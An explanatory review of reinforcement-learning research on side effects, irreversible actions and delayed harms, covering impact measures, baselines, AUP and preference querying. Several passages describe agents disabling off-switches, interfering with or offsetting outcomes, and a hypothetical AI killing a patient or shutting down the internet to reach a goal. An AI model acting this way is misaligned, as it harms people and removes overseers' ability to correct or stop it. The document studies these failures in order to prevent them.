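# Penalising indirect and delayed harm through reward: side effects, irreversible actions and unmodelled consequences

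## Why a reward leaves harms out, and why delay makes it worse

Reinforcement learning scores a program's actions with a number, called the reward, and trains the program to make high-scoring actions more likely. Through this training, the program learns to avoid a harm only if the harm lowers its reward. But designers write rewards for a task, and carrying out a task usually affects more of the world than the reward covers, sometimes long after the program has finished. Researchers who study side effects look for ways to make a program avoid the harms its reward leaves out.

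The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because a detour takes time and breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short an electrical socket or damage the walls, and no designer can be sure of having thought of every such disruption. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that maximises it may do serious damage for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues expect such disruptions to be bad on average, because the way a room is already arranged partly reflects what people wanted from it.

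### The basic terms

Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual definitions. The agent is the program that makes decisions, and the environment is whatever it acts on. A state describes the environment at one moment: where the robot, the box and the vase are. An action is one decision, such as a step to the left. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total of rewards, and in that total each reward shrinks by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

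total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A designer can write the reward as a formula or derive it from people's judgements. In training from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, places this stage in 2022 and 2023. Developers then moved to rewards for correct answers in mathematics and programming, and from 2024 to LLM agents, which are large language models that act through tools such as a terminal, a browser or a company's software. The move to agents matters most here because a chatbot's bad answer is text that somebody may ignore, whereas an agent can delete files or disrupt a running service, as Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *JANUS*.

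Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, defined a side effect on the podcast AXRP as an impact on the environment that the agent's objective did not require. If a robot breaks a vase it could have walked round, that is a side effect. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares this with breaking eggs to make an omelette, which is just as permanent but which the task requires. An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state afterwards, or only at great cost. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) counts a broken vase as irreversible, but not marks on a wall, which somebody can paint over even if the robot cannot. Often the sensible aim is just to preserve the option of restoring the earlier state. In one task from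 *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, a box stands in the agent's way, and the agent should reach its goal while keeping the option of moving the box back.

Some effects arrive late, as when an agent described by Krakovna and colleagues puts a vase on a moving conveyor belt and the vase breaks when it reaches the end. Connecting the two events requires a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, where the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the knob on high and the igniter pressed, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. To work out what would have happened with a low flame, one replaces the equation for the flame with "flame = 1", keeps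 the other equations, and recalculates. The meat now comes out rare, but the knob is still on high because changing a variable alters only its effects, not its causes. The model has no variable for oxygen because its builder assumes there is enough. The builder makes the same kind of assumption about everything else outside the model, so a harm that runs through an omitted variable will not appear in the answer to any "what if" question.

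### An older form of the difficulty

In the 1960s, researchers in classical AI, who wrote a robot's knowledge as sentences in formal logic, met a problem similar to that of the vase. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969 as the frame problem, which is how to state what an action changes without also stating everything it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* gives an example with one rule for painting an object and another for moving it. If a robot paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, it doesn't follow from these rules alone that the object in the garden is blue, because neither rules out that moving an object changes its colour. Someone has to add that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. M actions and N properties require almost M × N extra rules, so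 100 actions and 1,000 properties require nearly 100,000.

Logicians found workable solutions that assume an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. The encyclopedia's entry calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved". The wider question of how a robot could know which consequences of an action are relevant is still in dispute. For example, a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard should update its record of the cup's location. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but the robot has no reason to check for spoons unless it already suspects that one matters.

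Amodei et al. and Krakovna et al. both note that side effects are related to the frame problem, but the two problems involve different defaults. Logicians assumed that an action changes nothing beyond its stated effects, which is usually true. A reward for a single task treats everything outside the task as unimportant, even though other things usually matter too.

### What grows with the length of the chain

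In the vase example, the harm is immediate and easy to see. Four separate difficulties grow as more steps come between the action and the harm.

Designers struggle to list harms in advance, even those only one step from the machine's action. Saisubramanian and colleagues collected cases in which a machine did its task well by its own measure but caused harm. A self-driving car that minimises travel time should drive fast through puddles, which soaks people on the pavement. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and locked into it. This danger came to light only after the product reached Asian homes. Designers miss such harms because machines are used in different places from where they were tested, and because people differ in what they mind. The list grows quickly as the chain of events gets longer. If each event can lead to five others,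 a designer has 125 outcomes to consider three links away and 15,625 six links away.

People can agree that a harm should be avoided and still fail to foresee it, because foreseeing it requires knowing what would cause it. Xiong and colleagues construct a scenario in which an agent has set up a lighting tool for the game engine Unity. The tool relies on an NVIDIA graphics driver and on a component that this driver supports. Later the agent plans to install a newer driver so that it can train a model on the same machine, but the new driver would make the component unavailable and the lighting tool would stop running. Any designer would agree that an agent should not break a user's working setup, but to avoid doing so the agent must also know about the dependency and remember it when the update looks routine. Prediction errors compound over longer periods, and some effects cannot be forecast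 at all. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gives the example of a butterfly whose wingbeat alters all the weather a year later.

Even when the reward counts a harm, training must still connect that harm with the action that caused it. Pignatelli and colleagues trace this credit assignment problem to Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that a vast number of internal decisions lie behind each final success. The same is true of a final failure. Zhang reports that LLM agents in training take from 10 to more than 100 turns, with a single reward at the end. Simple methods spread that reward evenly over the whole run, so when a run fails, one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Side effects are harder to correct when the run succeeds and the damage appears only a week later, because the harmful call then receives the same credit as every other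 action and training makes it more likely.

More data of the same kind may not help. Zhang constructs a case in which a hidden coin toss decides whether an agent takes action A or B, and the agent succeeds every time. In one possible world, A would work on every toss, but B works only on the tosses that lead to B. In the other, the roles are reversed. The log of actions and outcomes is identical in both worlds, but choosing A instead of B raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points in the first and lowers it by the same amount in the second. Telling them apart requires restoring the exact earlier state and trying the other action, which is possible in a simulator but rarely in a working office.

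The problem is still unsolved. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) starts from the observation that a reward at the end of a long run does not show which decisions deserve credit. Its method combines a score for the whole run with scores for single steps, and it had the highest success rates of the methods compared on simulated household and shopping tasks. Those tests measure whether the agent finished its task, so they are weak evidence about harm that appears afterwards.

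Blame for a delayed harm is harder to assign when other people contribute to it. Suppose the robot clears its path by lifting the vase onto a narrow shelf beside a door, and an hour later somebody slams the door and the vase falls and breaks. The vase would still be whole if the robot had left it alone, or if the person had closed the door gently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the basic test for a cause as "If event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred". Both actions pass this test, so it gives no way to divide the blame between them. If a visitor would have put the vase on the same shelf anyway, the test no longer counts the robot's action as a cause. Forty years of debate have left serious doubt that any simple version of the test will work. People's choices are also not always independent of what an agent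 does. For example, the person may have slammed the door because the robot was noisy.

Work on credit assignment offers limited help with this. Pignatelli and colleagues expressly set aside the question of which of several agents is responsible for an outcome. Only 7 of the 42 papers that Zhang examined closely had a mechanism for cases where one agent's action changes what another does next. The agents in that literature are programs, which an experimenter can at least run again.

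### A worked example of discounting

The discount factor makes one of these difficulties worse by design. Take a factor of 0.99 per step, and a harm that the reward counts at 100. If the harm arrives 100 steps after the action, its weight in the agent's total at the time of acting is

100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37.

After 1,000 steps it is

100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004.

An immediate gain of 1 outweighs that second harm more than two hundred times over, so an agent that maximises the discounted total will take the gain. It will accept a harm of 100 for an immediate gain of 1 whenever the harm is at least 459 steps away, or about fifteen months if a step is a day. A discount factor of 0.999 moves this threshold to about 4,600 steps but does not remove it.

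Designers discount future rewards for practical reasons, such as keeping the sum finite when a task has no end. If the task does end, they can set the discount factor to 1, so that a late harm keeps its full weight. This removes one obstacle to attributing the harm to the early action that caused it, though the learner must still identify that action among all the others. The other three difficulties remain. Someone must have included the harm in the reward, the agent must be able to foresee it, and if other people acted in between, someone must decide how much of the harm to attribute to the agent.

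### Four answers, and where they part

Researchers have tried four main approaches to this problem. The first, impact measures, penalises change in general. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, for instance, penalise an action for the options it closes off. A second approach has the agent ask people which effects they mind, or learn this from their corrections. A third defines harm causally, as leaving someone worse off than they would have been under a stated default action. The fourth keeps distant outcomes out of the objective, so that the agent gains nothing by steering them.

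Which of these four approaches looks best depends on four questions. Can an agent recognise harmful change without knowing what people value? How far ahead can the agent, or anyone else, predict an action's consequences? Does training against known destructive actions, such as deleting a database, carry over to actions that nobody thought to include? Can any of the four approaches deal with a harm that changes what people believe or want but leaves every object in place?

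## Penalising change in general: impact measures

A designer who cannot list the harms in advance can make change itself expensive, because most serious damage involves a large change to the world. Nearly all impact measures fit one formula:

reward = task reward − λ × deviation from a baseline

The baseline is the state or course of events with which the designer compares the agent's effects. The deviation measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and λ sets the penalty for each unit of deviation. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) say the approach concerns the "do nothing else" part of an instruction to do the task and do nothing else.

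A designer could also ban irreversible changes outright, but that would rule out every task that requires one, such as making an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty because the agent can weigh it against the reward for the task. The agent would then break eggs to make an omelette, but wouldn't break a vase to save a second or two.

### The proposal of Armstrong and Levinstein

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had a far more powerful machine in mind than a robot that carries boxes. A very capable AI with the goal of filtering spam could achieve it by shutting down the internet. If its goal were to cure a woman's cancer, it could kill her and destroy every cell in her body. Any list of forbidden harms would have to keep growing with the machine's power, so they proposed a general penalty instead:

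U = u − μR

Here u scores the task, R scores the impact, and μ has the same role as λ. u has an upper limit, set so that the AI can get close to it without much difficulty. R has no limit, so a large enough impact outweighs any success at the task.

Their baseline is the world in which the AI never turns on. To give that world a real probability, they imagine sending the "on" signal along a wire through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then estimates what the future looks like if the signal arrives (X) and if it does not (¬X).

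A comparison in full detail would be useless, because every action shifts some atoms and the differences spread for ever. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by millions or billions of coarse variables. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one combination of values for all these variables, the penalty can be the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination:

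R = max over V of |P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X)|

The variables are included because an AI that was taking over the world would find it very hard to leave all of them undisturbed. The method works even if nobody cares about the brightness of the South Pole.

Using probabilities also deals with small actions that have large, unpredictable effects. Suppose the AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins as a result. Any number of trivial events could have swung such a close election, and nobody could have predicted that this one would. Alice's chance of winning, as estimated beforehand, is about the same with the AI on or off, so R stays low.

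Armstrong and Levinstein identify a serious problem with setting μ. An operator could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But the useful range may be very narrow. The operator might lower μ a million times with no effect, then skip the useful range in the next step and land in the dangerous one. There may even be no safe value, because if people notice that the AI has done anything, they will report and discuss it, and that alone could affect economic policy or the later development of AI.

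They get round this by exempting the intended result from the penalty, since people can usually describe the good they want better than the harms they fear. Suppose the AI has to recommend one of a thousand stocks. The designer compares only worlds in which the recommended stock went on to beat all the others. A random choice would have produced such a world one time in a thousand, so the penalty doesn't apply to a successful tip, but it still applies to whatever else makes the AI's world unusual.

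Nobody can calculate a penalty over billions of variables, so later researchers turned to measures that a program can compute in a small simulated world. They had to choose a baseline and a way to measure deviation from it. Krakovna and colleagues examined the two choices separately and found that each produces its own kind of bad behaviour.

### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. It works in a room where nothing moves except the agent. To show what happens when other things move too, Krakovna and colleagues built a miniature conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a customer eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it needs the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt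 on the way.

An agent penalised for departures from the starting state can have a reason to take away a customer's lunch. Once the customer has eaten, nobody can restore that state, so the agent can avoid the penalty by removing the dish first. Without the penalty, it would gain nothing from touching the dish. Researchers call this behaviour interference, in which an agent stops events that would have happened anyway in order to keep the world at its baseline.

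The inaction baseline removes this incentive. It is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi then too, so the agent is not penalised for letting it happen.

The inaction baseline causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. In a variant of the restaurant, the object on the belt is a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Suppose the episode lasts 20 steps, the vase would have broken at step 4, and the agent loses one point for each later step with an intact vase. An agent that rescues the vase and leaves it alone loses 16 points and ends with 34. If it rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back so that it breaks at step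 6, it loses only 2 points and ends with 48. This is called offsetting, which means undoing the good results of a task so that the world returns to its baseline.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. At each step, the designer compares the result of the agent's action with the result of doing nothing at that step, taking its earlier actions as given. The agent is penalised once for lifting the vase off the belt, at the same time as it earns the reward. From then on, the vase is safe in the baseline too, so leaving it there brings no penalty and putting it back would be a new deviation.

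Each baseline rests on an assumption about why the world is worth preserving. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that things were already in good order. One who uses inaction from the start assumes that they would have come into good order if left alone. Turner and colleagues, who use the stepwise version, assume that people and other processes keep adjusting to whatever the agent does, and that the agent should leave those adjustments alone as well. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also adopts the stepwise baseline because it doesn't penalise the same action twice and never penalises doing nothing.

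### Measuring the deviation

Most of the measures that researchers have tested depend on what the agent could still do, instead of on how different the world looks. The basic quantity is the reachability of one state from another:

reach(x, y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and E is the average over chance events. If γ is 1, reachability is the probability of ever reaching y from x, so in a world without chance it is either 1 or 0. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, so the measure also reflects delays in reaching states that the agent can still reach.

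Unreachability is the simplest deviation measure. With s for the current state and b for the baseline state, it is

d = 1 − reach(s, b)

A single irreversible action is enough to bring d to its maximum of 1, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, called this the "what the hell effect". Once the task has forced the agent to break an egg, it has no reason to be careful about anything else.

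Relative reachability replaces the one baseline state with all the states there are. For each state x, it records how much harder x is to reach from the current state than it would have been from the baseline, and it takes the average:

d = average over all x of max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

The "max" means that an option the agent has gained does not cancel out one that it has lost.

Take a world of ten states, all reachable from the baseline, where a box blocks the agent's way. If the agent pushes the box to one side, eight states remain reachable. If it pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out again, four remain. With γ at 1, relative reachability gives

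- (10 − 8) / 10 = 0.2 for the push to the side
- (10 − 4) / 10 = 0.6 for the push into the corner.

If the agent can't fully undo either push, unreachability gives 1 for both. Suppose the push to the side requires a detour that loses the agent one point, and the agent receives the penalty once. Under relative reachability, it takes the detour when 0.4 × λ is greater than 1, so λ must be above 2.5. Under unreachability, the two penalties are equal, so no value of λ makes the detour worthwhile.

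Relative reachability treats every state as equally worth reaching. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces the list of states with a list of other goals, called auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. For every auxiliary goal, the program calculates how well the agent could do if it pursued that goal from now on, and the penalty is the change in those figures. In the notation that Krakovna and colleagues use to compare the measures,

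d = average over goals r of |V_r(b) − V_r(s)|

where V_r is the highest total reward the agent could collect under goal r. If each goal consists of reaching one particular state, AUP becomes a form of relative reachability.

The version that Turner and colleagues tested works on actions. Let Q_r(s, a) be the best total that the agent could achieve under goal r after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

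penalty(s, a) = sum over r of |Q_r(s, a) − Q_r(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = sum over r of Q_r(s, ∅)

reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

Dividing the penalty by the scale keeps the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards from affecting the result. Suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 6 if the agent waits, and 4 each if it walks through a vase. The penalty is 6 + 2 = 8 and the scale is 10 + 6 = 16, so with λ at 0.67 the agent loses 0.67 × 8/16, or about 0.34, from its task reward. In the experiments of Turner and colleagues, the goal was worth 1 and the discount factor was 0.996, so reaching the goal two steps earlier gained the agent only about 0.008, which makes a detour round the vase clearly better.

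The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues treat design as a repeated process in which the designer writes a reward, watches the agent, and corrects the reward. A correction comes too late if the agent has already wrecked the equipment, so the agent should preserve its ability to pursue whatever reward the designer settles on. Nobody knows that reward yet, but different goals often depend on the same things, such as a clean floor or a working machine, so damaging one of these hinders many goals at once. An agent that remains able to pursue a random sample of goals can therefore probably still pursue the right one.

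AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would leave the agent free to disable its off-switch. An agent achieves nothing while it is switched off, whatever its goal, so disabling the switch counts as a gain in ability compared with being shut down. The drawback, as Krakovna and colleagues observe, is that penalising every difference can also discourage changes that people would welcome.

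### Effects that arrive after the comparison

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harms. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. At the moment of the drop, the designer compares a world in which the vase has just left the agent's grip with one in which the agent is still holding it. The vase is whole in both. By the time it hits the ground a few seconds later, the baseline takes the drop as given, so the vase breaks in both worlds and the agent is never penalised for the breakage.

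Measures of ability can miss delayed effects for a related reason. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. With a discount factor of 0.996, that goal is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now. If the agent waits one step, the goal is still worth 249, because it could disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore only 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250.

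Inaction rollouts fix this by comparing two simulated futures in which the agent does nothing further. One starts from the state that follows the agent's action, and the other starts from the baseline state. In the first simulation the vase falls and breaks, and in the second it stays in the agent's hand. The comparison now includes this difference, so the program penalises the action that caused it.

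Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, so anything that happens after that step is not penalised. Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted average over all later steps. If the two futures differ permanently from step k onwards, the difference has a weight of γᵏ in their average. Their formula therefore has no cut-off, but later harms count for less, as they do in a discounted reward. With either method, the simulator has to run at least as long as the delay and correctly predict what happens in between.

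A rollout can also misjudge the action because it assumes that the agent does nothing afterwards. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that an agent that jumps may have planned how to land, but the rollout doesn't let it carry out that plan. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

Even with accurate rollouts, the stepwise baseline fails when the task itself requires an action with a harmful delayed effect. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must open its front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door behind it. Once the agent is outside, the stepwise baseline contains an open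 door and a vase that is about to fall, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty, while closing it takes time. An agent with the inaction baseline would close the door, because in that baseline it never left the house and the vase is still standing.

Closing the door is a kind of offsetting, since the agent undoes an effect of its own earlier action. People want it to close the door but not to put the rescued vase back on the belt. The two cases differ in whether the effect was part of the task's purpose. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) recommend going back to the inaction baseline and writing the task reward so that the agent earns reward for every step on which the vase is safe. The agent would then lose reward by putting the vase back.

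Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, if the reward for finished states is high enough to prevent offsetting, it may also lead the agent to ignore side effects that occur in those states. Second, many tasks have no finished state and give reward continuously. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that offsetting remains unsolved, but suggest that a designer with a causal graph of the task could forbid the agent to undo anything that follows from reaching the goal and let it undo everything else.

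### What the gridworld tests found

Turner and colleagues ran the experiments in five gridworlds, which are simulated boards of a few squares where the agent moves up, down, left or right or stays put. In the first three, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person or disabling an off-switch, respectively. In the fourth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back. In the fifth, it had to leave alone a pallet that was on its way to somebody. Each run lasted at most 20 steps. The agent observed a reward of 1 for completing the task but not the penalty of 2 that the experimenters recorded for a side effect.

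Each trial used a new random draw of 30 auxiliary goals. Every agent except the standard learner and "model-free AUP" could use a perfect simulator to look nine steps ahead. Model-free AUP learned by trial and error and compared single steps without rollouts. The other AUP variants each changed one design choice.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase rescue | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
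| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP with stepwise baseline and rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

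The agent without a penalty passes the vase and pallet tests because those tests check for bad behaviour that only a badly designed penalty causes. The other agents' failures come from their design. The inaction baseline leads to offsetting, and the starting-state baseline leads to interference. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains in reachability as well as losses. If so, the results support those design choices more than they support AUP over relative reachability.

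AUP needs surprisingly few auxiliary goals. Five goals drawn at random were enough to discourage side effects, whereas if goals were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number before one did so. AUP also needs much less computation than exact relative reachability, which compares every pair of states (10,000 pairs in a world of 100 states).

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of three baselines and three deviation measures in the sushi, vase and box worlds. Their results mostly agree with the table. With the starting-state baseline, agents penalised using relative reachability or AUP took the sushi off the belt. Agents penalised using unreachability pushed the box into the corner with every baseline. They left the sushi on the belt even with the starting-state baseline, but only because they could not return to the starting state whatever they did, so the penalty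 was always at its maximum and did not affect their choices. With the stepwise baseline, agents using relative reachability or AUP did well in all three worlds.

Relative reachability also did well with the inaction baseline when γ was 1 and the measure counted only losses. Taking the vase off the belt removes no options, because the agent can always put it back, so the action incurs no penalty for the agent to offset. The two groups got different results for AUP with the starting-state baseline. It disabled the off-switch in the tests of Turner and colleagues but left it alone in those of Krakovna and colleagues.

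These tests can show that a design has a particular flaw, as they were built to do, but they are weaker evidence that a design without those flaws would be safe elsewhere. Krakovna and colleagues call avoiding these behaviours "a bare minimum". They also chose λ for each penalty in each world by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw. A designer who could already write a program to score behaviour against those preferences would have little need for an impact measure.

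### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

The measures so far rest on an intuition that lost options are bad. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues derives a similar measure from a reason: side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. If it breaks the vase today, it cannot put flowers in the vase tomorrow. So in place of a penalty, the agent receives a bonus for how well it could perform an unknown future task from the state it is in:

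bonus(s) = β × D × average over tasks i of V_i(s)

V_i(s) is the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i. Each future task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely. D is 1 at the end of the current task. Before that it is 1 − γ, because the agent treats each step as having a small chance of being the last. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter, and the experimenters used the highest value at which the agent still completed its current task. They can set β this way without knowing which side effects people mind.

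In this form, the method makes the agent interfere. The agent takes the sushi away from the customer because eating it would make some possible future tasks impossible and reduce the agent's bonus. This incentive is hard to avoid. Krakovna and colleagues analyse a world with two states, where the earlier state changes into the later one by default and the change can't be reversed. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent gains by blocking the change unless tasks in the later state are at least 100 times as likely as tasks in the earlier one.

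The method therefore needs a baseline policy, a default way of acting such as doing nothing. The program runs this policy from the start of the episode for as many steps as the agent has taken. An imaginary second agent then starts from the resulting state and attempts the same future task as the real agent, which gets the bonus only when both have finished. If they need n and n′ steps, the task is worth γ to the power of the larger number. In the sushi restaurant, the customer has eaten by default, so the second agent can never complete a task that needs the sushi. The real agent earns nothing for such tasks whatever it does, so it has no reason to touch the dish. In the vase example, the second agent finds the vase intact, so a real agent that has broken it loses the bonus.

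This allowed Krakovna and colleagues to define interference exactly. A bonus creates an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more than the baseline policy. They proved that their method creates no such incentive in a world without chance, where it gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. But suppose a person walks into the room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should stay out of the way when the person would knock it over, and otherwise avoid breaking it. To check this, the designer has to compare the agent's run with a default run in which the random events turn out the same way. A simulator can do this by repeating its random numbers, but the researchers do not see how to do it outside a simulator.

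The experiments compared the future-task method with an agent that received no bonus and with one that received a bonus only for being able to return to the starting state. One test was a new puzzle in which the agent collects coins and boxes stand in the way. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent with the return bonus lost it on collecting a coin, and then pushed every box against a wall. When the future-task bonus was computed exactly, it led to no side effects in the vase world, the box world or the puzzle with two boxes. The agent took the sushi in every episode without the baseline policy and in none with it.

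The exact calculation ran out of memory on the puzzle with three boxes. A neural network that estimated the values for many tasks at once could handle the puzzle, but the agent still caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 without the bonus. In the simple vase world, the agent caused 0.12 side effects per episode with the network and none with the exact method.

### When doing nothing is not a safe default

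All the later designs depend on the agent having a harmless way to do nothing. A cleaning robot can stand still, but Krakovna and colleagues note that for an agent driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. The car is then already wrecked in the stepwise baseline, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. Continuing to follow the road would be a better default, but designers would then have to work out a sensible default for each kind of job, which is the sort of work impact measures were meant to spare them. Lindner and colleagues regard this as a problem that researchers must solve before using these methods for tasks that need continuous control.

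They also found that λ was still hard to set. If small movements have large and unpredictable consequences, every ordinary action counts as a large deviation, and the agent does nothing until λ is so low that the penalty no longer prevents real harm. Armstrong and Levinstein had suggested comparing probabilities instead of single courses of events. This would help, but as far as Lindner and colleagues knew in 2021, nobody had built a working method on that idea. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from AUP and adjusts λ while the agent operates. It offers a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run, but somebody still has to specify which outcomes are undesirable.

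Turner and two co-authors extended AUP to more complex environments. Other researchers have trained programs to recognise irreversible actions from the order in which observations usually appear. Researchers disagree about whether an agent could escape an impact penalty by building a second agent to act for it. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that it could not if the penalty's formula doesn't refer to the agent itself.

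Little of this work has been used to train LLM agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly looked for side effects when evaluating these agents. The gridworld methods would be hard to transfer without changes, because a company's software has far too many states to list. A designer would also have to simulate the software together with its users to find out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

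## Asking people which effects they mind

An impact measure can penalise an agent both for breaking eggs to make an omelette and for breaking a vase in its hurry, and only the task reward makes the eggs worth breaking. Some researchers think this misses why the vase matters. People want the eggs broken but not the vase, and a count of lost options doesn't include that preference. Amodei and colleagues similarly observed that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. On this view, the agent should learn which effects people mind.

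An agent cannot ask about everything, because a house contains thousands of things it might change and nobody would answer that many questions. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn people's preferences from a few well-chosen questions, from feedback on the agent's behaviour, or from evidence people have already left behind.

### Choosing which questions to ask

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the world as a list of features, such as whether each door is open and whether the carpet is clean. The user has told the agent that it may change some features and must not change others. The agent doesn't know whether it may change the rest, and treats them as forbidden until the user gives permission.

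In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. The other routes go through a closed door, and the robot either pushes one of two boxes aside or walks round them. The robot would gain nothing by touching a third box or another closed door, so it has no reason to ask about them.

The algorithm finds the features worth asking about by planning repeatedly. It first plans as if the user had permitted everything, which gives the route over the carpet. It then forbids the carpet and plans again, which adds the door and a box to the features found. It keeps forbidding combinations of these features until no new features appear. In the example, the four relevant features have 16 combinations, but the algorithm rules out 11 in advance because they would produce nothing new, so it plans only five times.

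Suppose the agent may interrupt the user just once, with a question about k features. It chooses the question q with the smallest maximum regret:

regret(q) = max over A and q′ of [value(q′, A) − value(q, A)]

A is the set of features the user would in fact let the agent change, q′ is any other question of the same size, and value(q, A) is the value of the best safe route after the user answers q.

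For example, suppose the robot has a safe route of 20 steps and may ask about one feature. Crossing the carpet would take 5 steps and going through the door would take 12. If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user forbids it but would have allowed the door. The robot then takes 20 steps instead of 12, so the regret is 8. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the user would have allowed only the carpet, and the regret is 15. The robot therefore asks about the carpet, without needing to estimate how likely the user is to agree.

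The experiment used 1,500 random layouts of a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets. Carpeted squares were free to cross, other squares cost up to one point each, and the robot didn't know which carpets it was allowed to dirty. There was always a safe path along the edge. The algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, which became much slower as k grew. Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that builds up the question greedily. It often did as well as the algorithm when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but fell furthest behind when it could ask about four and all ten were relevant.

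Users can also attach conditions to a permission, such as allowing the robot to open a door as long as it has closed it by the end. This would help with the agent from the previous section that leaves its front door open when it goes to the shop, because the user can say directly that closing the door is welcome.

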